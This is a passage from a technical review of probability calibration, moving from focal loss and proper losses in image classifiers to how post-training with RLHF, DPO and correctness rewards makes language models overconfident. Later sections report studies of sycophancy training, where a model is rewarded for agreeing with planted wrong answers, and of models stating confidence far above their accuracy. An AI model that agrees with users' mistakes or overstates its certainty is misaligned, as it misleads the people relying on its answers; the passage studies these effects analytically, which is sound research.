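Mukhoti and colleagues also tracked a ResNet-50 during 350 training passes over a set of small pictures in 10 classes. With log loss, both the loss and the ECE on test pictures began to rise after pass 150. The rise in loss came entirely from misclassified pictures. The loss on correctly classified pictures kept falling, so the network was becoming more confident in both its correct and incorrect predictions.

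Like the boosted full trees, a network that classifies its training data perfectly can always lower the training loss further by enlarging its weights, which makes its scores larger. In the training data, every η appears to be 1.

The focal loss has the same optimum here, since its distortion map leaves a probability of 1 unchanged. Mukhoti and colleagues note that its minimiser still matches one-hot labels even though the loss is not proper. On memorised examples, the advantage of the focal loss therefore has to come from how fast training approaches the optimum. They show that the focal loss gradient for the last layer is the log-loss gradient multiplied by φ(q), the helper function from the inverse map. For γ = 3, φ drops below 1 once the correct class has a probability of about 0.25, and it is 0.004 at a probability of 0.9.

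Suppose gradient descent acts directly on the log-odds of a single training example, starting from a probability of 0.5. In the time log loss takes to raise the probability to 0.99, the focal loss with γ = 2 raises it to 0.89. Either loss would eventually bring the probability to 1, but training stops long before that. When γ is 7 or more, φ is already close to 0 at a probability of 0.5, and training can stall with the probability still near that value.

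The Brier score helps to separate slow growth from distortion because it is proper, but its gradient also fades as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. On the 100-class images, switching from log loss to the Brier score lowered the ECE by 11.0 percentage points, and switching from log loss to the focal loss lowered it by 12.4. So most of the focal loss's advantage there may have little to do with its being improper. On the film reviews, the Brier-score network was overconfident and the focal-loss network was underconfident, which slow growth alone doesn't explain.

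Stopping log-loss training early is an obvious alternative to using focal loss. Mukhoti and colleagues compared intermediate networks chosen for the best validation ECE, log loss or accuracy, and those trained with focal loss had lower test error and ECE under each criterion. Choosing by ECE improved the log-loss network's calibration but made its error rate much higher.

### The inverse map on house numbers and objects

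If the focal loss's bias and overfitting both affect a network, the inverse map should improve calibration when the bias is larger and worsen it when overfitting is larger. Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested this with residual networks of 8, 20, 44 and 110 layers on two sets of small images, SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (objects in ten classes). They set γ to 0, 1, 2 and 3, ran every setting ten times, and measured ECE before and after applying the inverse map.

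The inverse map greatly improved the 110-layer network's calibration on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, but made it worse on the object images. The map raises high probabilities, so it makes an already overconfident network more overconfident. Charoenphakdee and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of data, since SVHN is the larger set.

The low error rate on SVHN probably contributed too. The 110-layer network misclassified only about 2% of the house numbers, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most about two percentage points, and even a modest bias toward underconfidence from the focal loss would outweigh that.

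The best γ on the objects gives cleaner evidence for overfitting:

| Network | Training pictures | γ with the lowest ECE, without the inverse map |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | all | 0 |
| 20 layers | all | 1 |
| 110 layers | all | 2 |
| 110 layers | one tenth | 3 |

As depth increased from 8 to 110 layers, the error rate of the log-loss networks fell from about 13% to 6%, which left less room for overconfidence. The best γ still rose, as expected if deeper networks overfit more and need a larger opposing bias. The bottom row is harder to interpret because cutting the data also raised the error rate.

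Charoenphakdee and colleagues also reduced the overconfidence in two other ways. In one variant, they trained with label smoothing at α = 0.1. In the other, they trained normally and then chose the temperature that minimised the focal loss on validation data. In both, a larger γ always worsened the raw ECE, and applying the inverse map largely corrected this on every dataset. In the second variant, fitting the temperature brought the network closer to the minimiser of the focal loss on new data, and the 110-layer network's raw calibration got worse, as the theory predicts for an improper loss.

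Charoenphakdee and colleagues also compared the losses on 30 other datasets, using linear models and networks with one hidden layer. On most of these, the focal loss was worse calibrated than log loss, and the inverse map brought its ECE to a level similar to that of log loss. Such small models have less capacity to memorise their training data, so the focal loss has less overconfidence to offset. Mukhoti and colleagues report ten wins out of eleven for the focal loss, mainly with large networks trained on small sets of images, where overfitting is strong.

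### What a proper loss guarantees

A proper loss removes the built-in bias but not the rest of the error. Błasiok and colleagues show exactly when the remaining error does not appear in the reliability diagram. For a strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its outputs can lower its expected loss on the population.

Let a be the share of positives among all the cases to which a two-label model gives the same probability q. The expected loss on this group depends only on a and q, and replacing q with a lowers it whenever the two differ. So if q equals a in every group, no replacement can lower the loss.

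No network satisfies the condition perfectly, so Błasiok and colleagues prove an approximate version. They call the reduction in loss available from smooth adjustments the post-processing gap, and they measure miscalibration with a smoothed relative of ECE. For squared error,

(calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (calibration error)

Suppose a model reports 0.9 for each of 100 scans, 80 of which show the disease. Its calibration error is 0.1 and its expected squared error is 0.17. Changing every report to 0.8 lowers the squared error to 0.16. This gap of 0.01 is exactly the lower limit. The inequality also limits the gap from above, so a model whose loss could fall noticeably after a simple adjustment must be miscalibrated.

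Only some models can make such adjustments during training. A decision tree can change the prediction in any leaf. A deep network can represent a smooth adjustment with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect a well-trained one to have found it. Logistic regression can only multiply its inputs by weights and add a constant, so it may be unable to make the correction it needs. Błasiok and colleagues construct an example in which logistic regression minimises log loss over the whole population and is still miscalibrated.

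The same argument applies to losses that are not proper. If no adjustment of a two-label network's outputs would lower its expected focal loss, then in every group q must be the best report for a, and the reliability diagram matches the focal loss's distortion map, with the observed frequency a in place of η. A network can therefore show the predicted distortion without accurately estimating the true probability of each case, as long as adjusting its outputs would not lower its expected focal loss on new data. Choosing a temperature that minimises the focal loss on validation data is a one-parameter adjustment of this kind, which is consistent with its effect in the experiments of Charoenphakdee and colleagues.

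For log loss, the prediction depends on the loss on new data. Older image classifiers fitted small training sets perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images. Many recent models train on so much data that the two losses are nearly the same. Błasiok and colleagues suggest this is why the newer models are often well calibrated and the older ones were not.

### Overconfidence with a correct model and ample data

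Overfitting can make a model overconfident even when the model is far too small to memorise its training data. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) studied logistic regression on data generated by a logistic model, so the model was of the right kind. The loss was proper, and there were many more examples than features. They prove that the fitted model is still overconfident at every confidence level between one half and 1, by an amount roughly proportional to the ratio of features to examples.

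Two errors in the fitted weights combine to make the model overconfident. On average the weights are too large, which makes the predicted log-odds too extreme. They also point in a slightly wrong direction, so high scores are partly due to noise. Suppose the true log-odds have a standard deviation of 1 across cases and the fitted weights are 15% too large. Among cases with a reported probability of 0.8, the true rate would then be 0.77. If the weights also point 25 degrees away from the true direction, the rate falls to 0.74.

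The sigmoid's shape causes part of the second effect. The curve flattens above one half, so an error that raises the log-odds adds less probability than an equal error that lowers them removes. Bai and colleagues show that any symmetric link that flattens this way leads to overconfidence. They also construct a link that curves the other way near one half. It produces slight underconfidence, but in their simulation only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

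In simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples, the measured calibration curves nearly matched the theoretical ones. Bai and colleagues then fitted logistic regression to 25,000 images in five classes, each with 3,072 features. The model was overconfident on the real labels and more so on artificial labels drawn from a fitted logistic model, so the overconfidence did not come from choosing the wrong model.

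The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, no regularisation, and a number of features that grows with the number of examples. If the number of features stays fixed as the data grow, classical theory predicts underconfidence about as often as overconfidence. A penalty on large weights also generally reduces the effect. The effect is still visible at eight examples per feature, the ratio in the picture experiment.

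### When a proper loss prefers one kind of error

On the hundred scans, reporting 0.7 gives a lower log loss than reporting 0.9, so a model that cannot report 0.8 may tend to be underconfident.

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, study this for forecasts of numerical quantities, such as next week's deaths from Covid-19. Such a forecast is a whole distribution, and it is overconfident if it is too narrow. They compare log loss with the continuous ranked probability (CRP) loss, which measures the squared distance between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step at the actual outcome. For a normally distributed quantity and a forecast with the right mean, the increase in expected loss over a perfect forecast is:

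| Loss | Variance twice the true value | Variance half the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.097 | 0.153 |
| CRP loss | 0.020 | 0.014 |

Log loss is lower for the forecast that is too wide, and CRP loss is lower for the one that is too narrow. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that this holds for CRP loss in every family of distributions that differ only in scale. For log loss, it holds in most of the scale families they examined, but not all. The choice of loss can affect rankings. In data from a Covid-19 forecasting project and a retail forecasting competition, teams with wide forecasts generally ranked at least as high under log loss as under CRP loss.

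These theorems do not cover class probabilities, although the scans show a similar asymmetry there. That asymmetry cannot explain why classifiers trained with log loss are so often overconfident, because it would make them underconfident.

### When the predicted distortion should appear

For a loss's distortion map to show in a reliability diagram, four conditions should hold:

- There is enough data for the training loss to be close to the loss on new cases.
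- The model is flexible enough to adjust its own outputs.
- Training has continued until such adjustments no longer help, and has stopped before the loss on new cases rises.
- The test cases come from the same population as the training cases.

The digits experiment of Shah and colleagues met all four closely, and the chest X-ray networks of Caplin and colleagues came close.

A change in the population can look like a distortion from the loss. If a disease is more common in the training data than where the model is used, the reported probabilities shift just as they would under a class weight. The loss also has little control over outputs far from the training data. Lane cites an argument that the piecewise-linear units in most modern networks cause overconfidence there.

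Large modern models meet the first and third conditions more often than the networks of a decade ago. According to Lane's review, Minderer and colleagues found that a network's architecture matters more for calibration than its size, and that recent image classifiers, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) attributes the good calibration of base language models to developers monitoring the loss on held-out text and stopping training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers instead monitor the error rate and often continue training while the test loss gets worse.

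Size and a proper loss do not guarantee good calibration, however. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) examines how calibration depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Networks trained with a recent optimiser called Muon had an ECE near zero on their training data but were severely overconfident on test data. Muon gives the correct class an unusually large lead over the other classes on training examples, and that lead does not carry over to new examples.

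Recent results with the focal loss are just as mixed. In *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025), its effect depended heavily on the network's architecture, and on one of three image datasets it gave worse calibration than training without any correction. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) cites reports of better calibration from both the focal loss and its opposite, the inverse focal loss, which gives more weight to easy examples. The reasoning that predicts underconfidence from the focal loss also predicts overconfidence from the inverse focal loss. Both can help only if the networks started with different errors, or if the losses changed how the networks learned as well as which predictions were optimal.

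A more direct test would be to train a large model with the focal loss on enough data that it sees each example only once. Memorisation could then do little to offset the bias, so the model should be underconfident, and the inverse map should correct it without any fitting.

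## What does post-training do to the probabilities of a language model's answers?

Pretraining a language model comes close to the conditions under which a distortion map should appear in the model's probabilities. The loss is log loss on the next token, so theory predicts no distortion. Post-training, the later stages that turn this text predictor into an assistant, introduces other objectives, most of which have a different optimum.

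This section is about the answer probability, which is the probability that the model generates a given answer. An evaluator can compute it from token probabilities or estimate it by repeated sampling. The confidence a model expresses in words is a separate output, shaped by its own incentives.

### What each stage rewards

Pretraining rewards a model for accurately predicting the probability of text, whether or not the text is true. If 70% of the documents that raise a question repeat a misconception, the model minimizes its loss by giving that misconception a probability of 0.7.

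Supervised fine-tuning continues with log loss, now on example answers. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of answers in those examples, so the way a developer selects them matters. Suppose a model faces 100 questions that it cannot tell apart, each with the same two possible answers. The first answer is right for 80 of them, and the model gives it with a probability of 0.8. A developer who samples one answer per question and keeps only the correct ones collects, on average, 0.8 × 80 = 64 copies of the first answer and 0.2 × 20 = 4 of the second. Log loss on these 68 examples is lowest when the model gives the first answer a probability of 64/68, or about 0.94. If the developer instead samples each question until the model answers it correctly, the examples contain 80 copies of the first answer and 20 of the second, and the probability that minimizes log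 loss stays at 0.8.

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to fit a reward model, which predicts how much raters will like an answer, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly under the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the compared pairs directly. Neither method rewards true probabilities, because the optimum depends on what raters prefer.

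Reinforcement learning on correctness replaces the raters with an automatic check, such as comparing the final number in a maths problem with the known solution. Each sampled answer gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the probability with which the model produced it.

### Reward for correctness alone

If η_k is the probability that answer k is correct and q_k is the probability that the model gives it, the expected reward is

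Σ η_k q_k

This is linear in the answer probabilities, as absolute loss is, so the optimum puts all the probability on the most likely answer. For the hundred questions, the best probability to report is 1.

With two answers, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds of the first answer is (2η − 1) × q(1 − q). The slope is positive whenever η is above one half, so even a slight advantage eventually leads to certainty. For the same q, it is three times as large at η = 0.8 as at η = 0.6, and it shrinks toward zero as q approaches 1. If training stops early, the model will therefore have moved furthest on the questions where one answer has a clear advantage.

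*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing always scores at least as well as admitting ignorance. A correctness check that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else has the same effect.

### A penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers often limit this drift by penalising the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version from before this stage. Write p_k for the reference model's probability of answer k and r_k for the answer's expected reward. The objective is then

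Σ q_k r_k − β Σ q_k log(q_k/p_k)

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, and β is its weight. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must make no difference, so r_k − β log(q_k/p_k) has to be equal for all answers. This gives

q_k ∝ p_k × exp(r_k/β)

Post-training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with the answer's expected reward. For the hundred questions, the two answers have reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their expected rewards are also 0.8 and 0.2. With β = 1, the odds rise from 4 to 4 × e^0.6 = 7.3, a probability of 0.88. With β = 0.2, they rise to 4 × e^3 = 80, a probability of 0.99.

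In general, if the reference model is calibrated in the strong sense that p equals η, then for two answers

log-odds of q = log-odds of η + (2η − 1)/β

| True probability η | Best report, β = 1 | Best report, β = 0.2 | Temperature that would undo β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.9994 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.9999 | 2.1 |

At β = 0.2, a single temperature nearly corrects the distortion: dividing the log-odds by 3 brings every report to within about three percentage points of η. The correction is not exact because, as the last column shows, the distortion does not multiply all log-odds by the same number, as a change of temperature would. It also differs from a class-weight tilt because the amount added to the log-odds depends on η.

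The top answer has the largest multiplier, so a model that starts with the true probabilities and reaches this optimum is never underconfident, however many answers there are. The model's final probability also increases with the true probability η, so a user who knew β could in principle solve for η. In practice, true probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99 both end up above 0.999 at β = 0.2, and a tiny training error would hide the difference.

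### Preference training follows approval

For a pair of answers A and B, DPO compares the model's log-ratio log(q_A/q_B) with the reference model's log(p_A/p_B). If Δ is the difference, the loss when a rater prefers A is −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the sigmoid. This is ordinary log loss, and it is strictly proper, but for the probability that a rater prefers A. If a share s of raters does so, the loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = s, which means

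log(q_A/q_B) = log(p_A/p_B) + (1/β) × log(s/(1 − s))

RLHF has the same optimum if its reward model is fitted to the same comparisons with log loss. Suppose the reference model gives both answers equal probability, 80% of raters prefer A, and β is 0.1. At the optimum, the model would generate A about a million times as often as B, because the 4-to-1 preference is raised to the power of 1/β, which is 10.

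In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) use the term preference collapse for models that favour an answer with a probability higher than the share of people who prefer it. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model settles on one option whether or not it is right. According to the formula, when the reference model is neutral, any β below 1 produces collapse even if training works as intended.

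If raters always preferred the correct answer, s would equal η, and a calibrated model's log-odds would be multiplied by 1 + 1/β, which is only a change of temperature. But real raters also respond to tone, length and agreement with their own views. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8, but 60% of raters prefer the wrong answer because it agrees with a user's mistaken belief. With β = 0.2, the probability of the correct answer falls to 0.35. The wrong answer is now more likely, and changing the temperature cannot reverse that.

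Most datasets also compare each pair of answers only once, so every preference looks unanimous. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Alignment Paradox* that the DPO gradient for a single pair keeps widening the gap between the two answers, however large the gap already is. Opposite preferences on similar pairs would stop this growth, but only if the model cannot memorise the pairs individually.

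### Answer probabilities before and after

OpenAI drew attention to the problem in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes calibration curves for part of the multiple-choice test MMLU. The pretrained model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, which rose to 0.074 after post-training with reinforcement learning.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that their RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, and that dividing the logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. They described this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature could not remove. Their result fits the pure stretch that ideal raters would produce, but it does not rule out the correctness formula, because a single temperature also roughly undoes that.

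The pattern persists in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used MMLU to compare six models before and after post-training. They tested the post-trained versions both with the base models' plain prompt and with the chat template, the markers that frame text as a conversation.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained (chat) | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained (plain) | ECE, post-trained (chat) |
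|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training made every model tested more accurate but worse calibrated. It raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13 on average, and using the chat template added another 0.03, so the prompt format explains only a small part of the change. In each family, calibration worsened more for the smaller model. Because the comparison covers each developer's whole post-training recipe, we can't tell from it which stage caused the change.

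### Confidence over meanings

Confidence is harder to measure on open questions than on multiple-choice tests, where the whole answer is one token. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so Nakkiran and colleagues, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure confidence over meanings. They sample 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and group those that give the same answer, using string matching for most maths answers and another language model for the rest. They take the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence, and score the model as correct if that group's answer is correct.

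Log loss is computed on tokens rather than meanings, so it is not obvious that it should calibrate this measure. Nakkiran and colleagues extend a result by Błasiok and colleagues that a model is calibrated when no simple adjustment of its outputs would lower its loss. Suppose that, on questions where 70% of a model's responses share a meaning, the shared answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its log loss by making every phrasing of that answer somewhat less likely. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn.

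A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to begin the adjustment with the first token. To do that, it must already have an estimate of how likely its response is to end up in each group. This leads to three predictions:

- Base models, which have only been through pretraining, should be calibrated when they answer directly.
- Models trained with objectives other than log loss need not be.
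- Step-by-step reasoning can break calibration even in base models, because a model usually cannot predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations. They used base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without step-by-step reasoning, and small models did as well as large ones. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

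The closest comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two, trained only with log loss, were much better calibrated. The comparison isolates the DPO stage, but that stage changed the data as well as the loss.

To test the mechanism, they trained a small add-on for five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model to predict, from the question alone, which answers each model would give. They did this for all three response styles on grade-school maths problems. Where the add-on predicted the model's answers well, the model also tended to be well calibrated. This supports the idea that a model needs to anticipate its own answer to be well calibrated, but the evidence is a correlation on one dataset.

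The theory applies only to questions that resemble the pretraining text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on a test built from common misconceptions. The theory also doesn't explain why post-trained models should be overconfident rather than underconfident, but the reward formulas above do.

### Underconfidence in step-by-step reasoning

On the maths problems, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the same answer and the other 20 reach various wrong answers. The measured confidence is 0.6, but on school-level problems the most common answer is almost always right. Any single attempt may contain a mistake, but taking the most common answer removes most of these mistakes.

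Reinforcement learning on correctness could improve calibration when a model is underconfident. If the most common answer has a probability of 0.6 and is right 98% of the time, the formula with β = 0.2 raises that probability to 0.99. The same increase harms calibration on harder problems, where the most common answer is more often wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models reasoning step by step were still underconfident on grade-school problems but overconfident on a set of mostly competition-level problems.

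### Stage by stage

Huang and colleagues followed Llama 3.1 8B through Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe with a published model for each stage. They asked each version 22,267 factual questions, many about obscure people and works, and counted the confident answers, those whose token probabilities had a geometric mean of at least 0.95. The last column below gives the share of confident answers that were wrong.

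| After this stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.5% | 0.3% (63 answers) | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% (258) | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% (621) | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on correctness | 24.6% | 3.8% (852) | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise the nearly fourteenfold rise in confident errors. The share of confident answers that were wrong only tripled, so much of that rise came from the model giving more confident answers overall. A three-token answer whose token probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.95 has a total probability of only 0.86, so an error rate above 5% among confident answers does not by itself prove overconfidence. Some counts in their tables are also inconsistent, with 38 confident errors listed for this base model in one place and 63 in another. The steady rise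 across stages is better evidence than any single figure.

Supervised fine-tuning doubled the share of wrong answers even though it uses log loss. That loss is proper for the example answers, which can contain facts the model has not learned. A model trained on such answers several times can learn to give each of them a probability near 1, and it may then also give high probabilities to wrong answers on questions it cannot answer correctly.

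*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared training with log loss, DPO and GRPO on identical data. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each sampled answer against others to the same question. Each run started from a post-trained Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and lasted 1,600 steps.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
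| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Log loss | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The averages cover seven tasks. On four, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. On the three with open answers, it was the probability of "Yes" when the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct. The training data included questions like this, so log loss directly rewarded the model for an accurate probability of being right, which ordinary fine-tuning on example answers does not do.

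Xie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning and DPO cause overconfidence. In their experiment, however, both slightly lowered the expected calibration error, which they attribute to the gain in accuracy. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better suited to testing whether further training reduces miscalibration than whether reinforcement learning or DPO causes it. Log loss removed most of the calibration error, while the other two objectives left most of it in place.

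The AUROC column helps show whether the information in the original probabilities survives post-training. GRPO left the ranking of right and wrong answers almost unchanged, as one would expect from an increasing map. But when Huang and colleagues measured confidence by how much repeated answers agreed in meaning, the AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51, barely better than chance, for post-trained ones. Part of the gap may come from the method, because ten samples cannot distinguish a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.9999.

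### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether rewarding sycophancy damages a model's answer probabilities. Sahoo trained one copy of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on prompts that contained a planted wrong answer. The reward was +1 for agreeing with that answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, plus a bonus for expressing certainty. A second copy received supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers. Sahoo tested both copies and the original model on 1,000 MMLU questions.

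| Model | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 |
| Sycophancy training | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 |

The rise from 0.097 to 0.103 is in the expected direction, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 38% of the time. The experiment found no calibration collapse, despite the title.

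This is weak evidence against the reward formula, because the test measured confidence on ordinary questions, which had no planted answer to agree with. Sycophancy training used β = 0.1, and the rewards for agreeing and contradicting differ by 2, so on prompts with a planted answer the optimum multiplies the odds of agreeing by about e^20, or 500 million. (This figure is rough because GRPO rescales its rewards.) But a model could be completely sycophantic on those prompts and still have unchanged probabilities on ordinary questions. A more informative test would measure the answer probabilities on questions that include a user's mistaken opinion.

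It is also unclear whether the original model had already been post-trained. Sahoo describes it as having raw pretrained weights, but attributes its resistance to the planted answers to instruction tuning. If it was already post-trained, that training may have done much of the damage before the experiment began.

Sahoo also tried to recalibrate the three models with matrix scaling, which fits a matrix of weights to the log-probabilities of the four options instead of a single temperature. After this correction, the ECE was 0.042 for the sycophantic model, 0.037 for the fine-tuned model and 0.060 for the original model. Sahoo interprets the gap between the first two as lasting damage from the reward, but this is hard to sustain because the original model never received that reward and had the highest ECE.

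### Restoring calibration

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that RLHF changes log-odds by a factor that varies, so a single temperature cannot fully correct them. They trained a small model to predict a separate temperature for each token, which improved calibration by 10 to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. The temperature required by the correctness formula also varies, from 3.5 for near-even questions to about 2 for near-certain ones at β = 0.2.

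Others return to log loss after the reward stage. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned preference-trained models on multiple-choice questions with known answers, which cut their ECE from 14–20% to 2–7%. They argue that a model can regain calibration without losing accuracy only up to a certain level of accuracy, beyond which further fine-tuning makes it overconfident again. For that case, they add a second loss term that groups questions by the model's confidence and pulls each group's confidence towards its accuracy. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also combines two objectives, one that spreads out the predictions to reduce overconfidence and one that preserves task performance.

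Another approach is to change the preference loss itself. Huang and colleagues cap the DPO margin, so that a pair stops influencing training once the model's implied probability of the rater's choice reaches about 0.98, or a lower value where the reference model was unsure. When they trained Mistral-7B for ten passes over the preference data with standard DPO, the ECE rose from 0.28 after the first pass to 0.41 after the tenth, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. With the cap, accuracy held steady, but the ECE still rose to 0.36. The cap limits how much each pair can change the model, but the loss still rewards predicting preferences rather than correctness.

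These repairs to the weights need training data, and most corrections after training need questions with known answers. *DiCal* (2026) does not need known answers because it adjusts the post-trained model's confidence to match the pretrained model's. This works only if the pretrained model is available and well calibrated on the questions being asked. The two models must also favour the same answer, because the pretrained model's confidence in one answer is little evidence of whether a different one is right. Earlier methods of this kind discard the questions on which the models disagree, which may well be the ones where post-training changed the model most.

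## What do rewards do to the confidence a language model states in words?

A language model's stated confidence is the number or phrase it writes when someone asks how sure it is. The model generates this text like any other, so it can write "90%" after an answer it would give in only half of repeated attempts. In this section, c is the stated confidence, q is the answer probability, and η is the chance that the answer is correct.

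### A correctness reward leaves the number free

Reinforcement learning on correctness gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model also states a confidence, its expected reward is

η × 1 + (1 − η) × 0 = η

The correctness reward does not depend on the stated confidence c. If each correct answer earns one point, a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right earns 80 points whether it writes 80%, 100% or 5% after each answer. The same reward does drive the answer probability towards 1. For stated confidence, the reward is proper but not strictly proper, like the error count. It has no distortion map because every c is optimal at every η.

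The individual training updates don't favour any number on average either, because every number the model could write after its reasoning and answer earns the same reward. The stated confidence can still drift during training, but only by chance or as a side effect of changes to the reasoning and to the weights that produce both the reasoning and the number.

### Where the overconfidence comes from

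Even so, models trained this way usually state far too much confidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO and a correctness reward, without asking for a confidence. They then asked for one on five maths tests:

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
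| After training | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. That puts average confidence at about 0.90 before training and 0.95 after, so most of the overconfidence was there before training. The ECE fell because accuracy rose more than confidence did. But the AUROC dropped almost to chance level, 0.5, so the stated confidence became even less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

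Ma and colleagues emphasise a different result, in which average confidence rose from 0.88 to 0.98 and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The overconfidence figures match their results for answer probability, and the confidence figures probably do too. The overconfidence measure is also hard to interpret. They define it as the part of the ECE that comes from overconfident bins, so it cannot exceed the ECE, yet the ECE for the trained model is only 0.248.

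Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found a more extreme case. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. After training on correctness alone, its accuracy was 63.0%, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that wrote "100%" after every answer would have the same scores. Before training, its accuracy was 39.7% and its ECE was 0.53, which implies an average stated confidence of about 93%.

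Preference training could produce such a starting point. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, and reward models inherit this preference. If the reward includes a small bonus b × c for sounding sure, the expected reward is η + bc. Because the correctness reward does not depend on c, any positive b makes the total highest at c = 1. But raters' preferences cannot be the whole explanation, because Damani and colleagues started from a model that had only been pretrained.

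Models also rarely express doubt unless asked. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones contained a hedge. Using hedges to separate right from wrong answers gave an AUROC of only 0.56.

### Adding a Brier penalty

The obvious remedy is to make the reward depend on the number. Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from the correctness reward, so that a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². The expected reward is

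η − η(1 − c)² − (1 − η)c²

The expected reward has slope 2(η − c) in c, so it is highest when the model states η. Its value there is η², which rises with η. An answer with an 80% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of 0.64, while one with a 20% chance has 0.04. The model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer more likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. The bonus for sounding sure would now shift the best number by only b/2.

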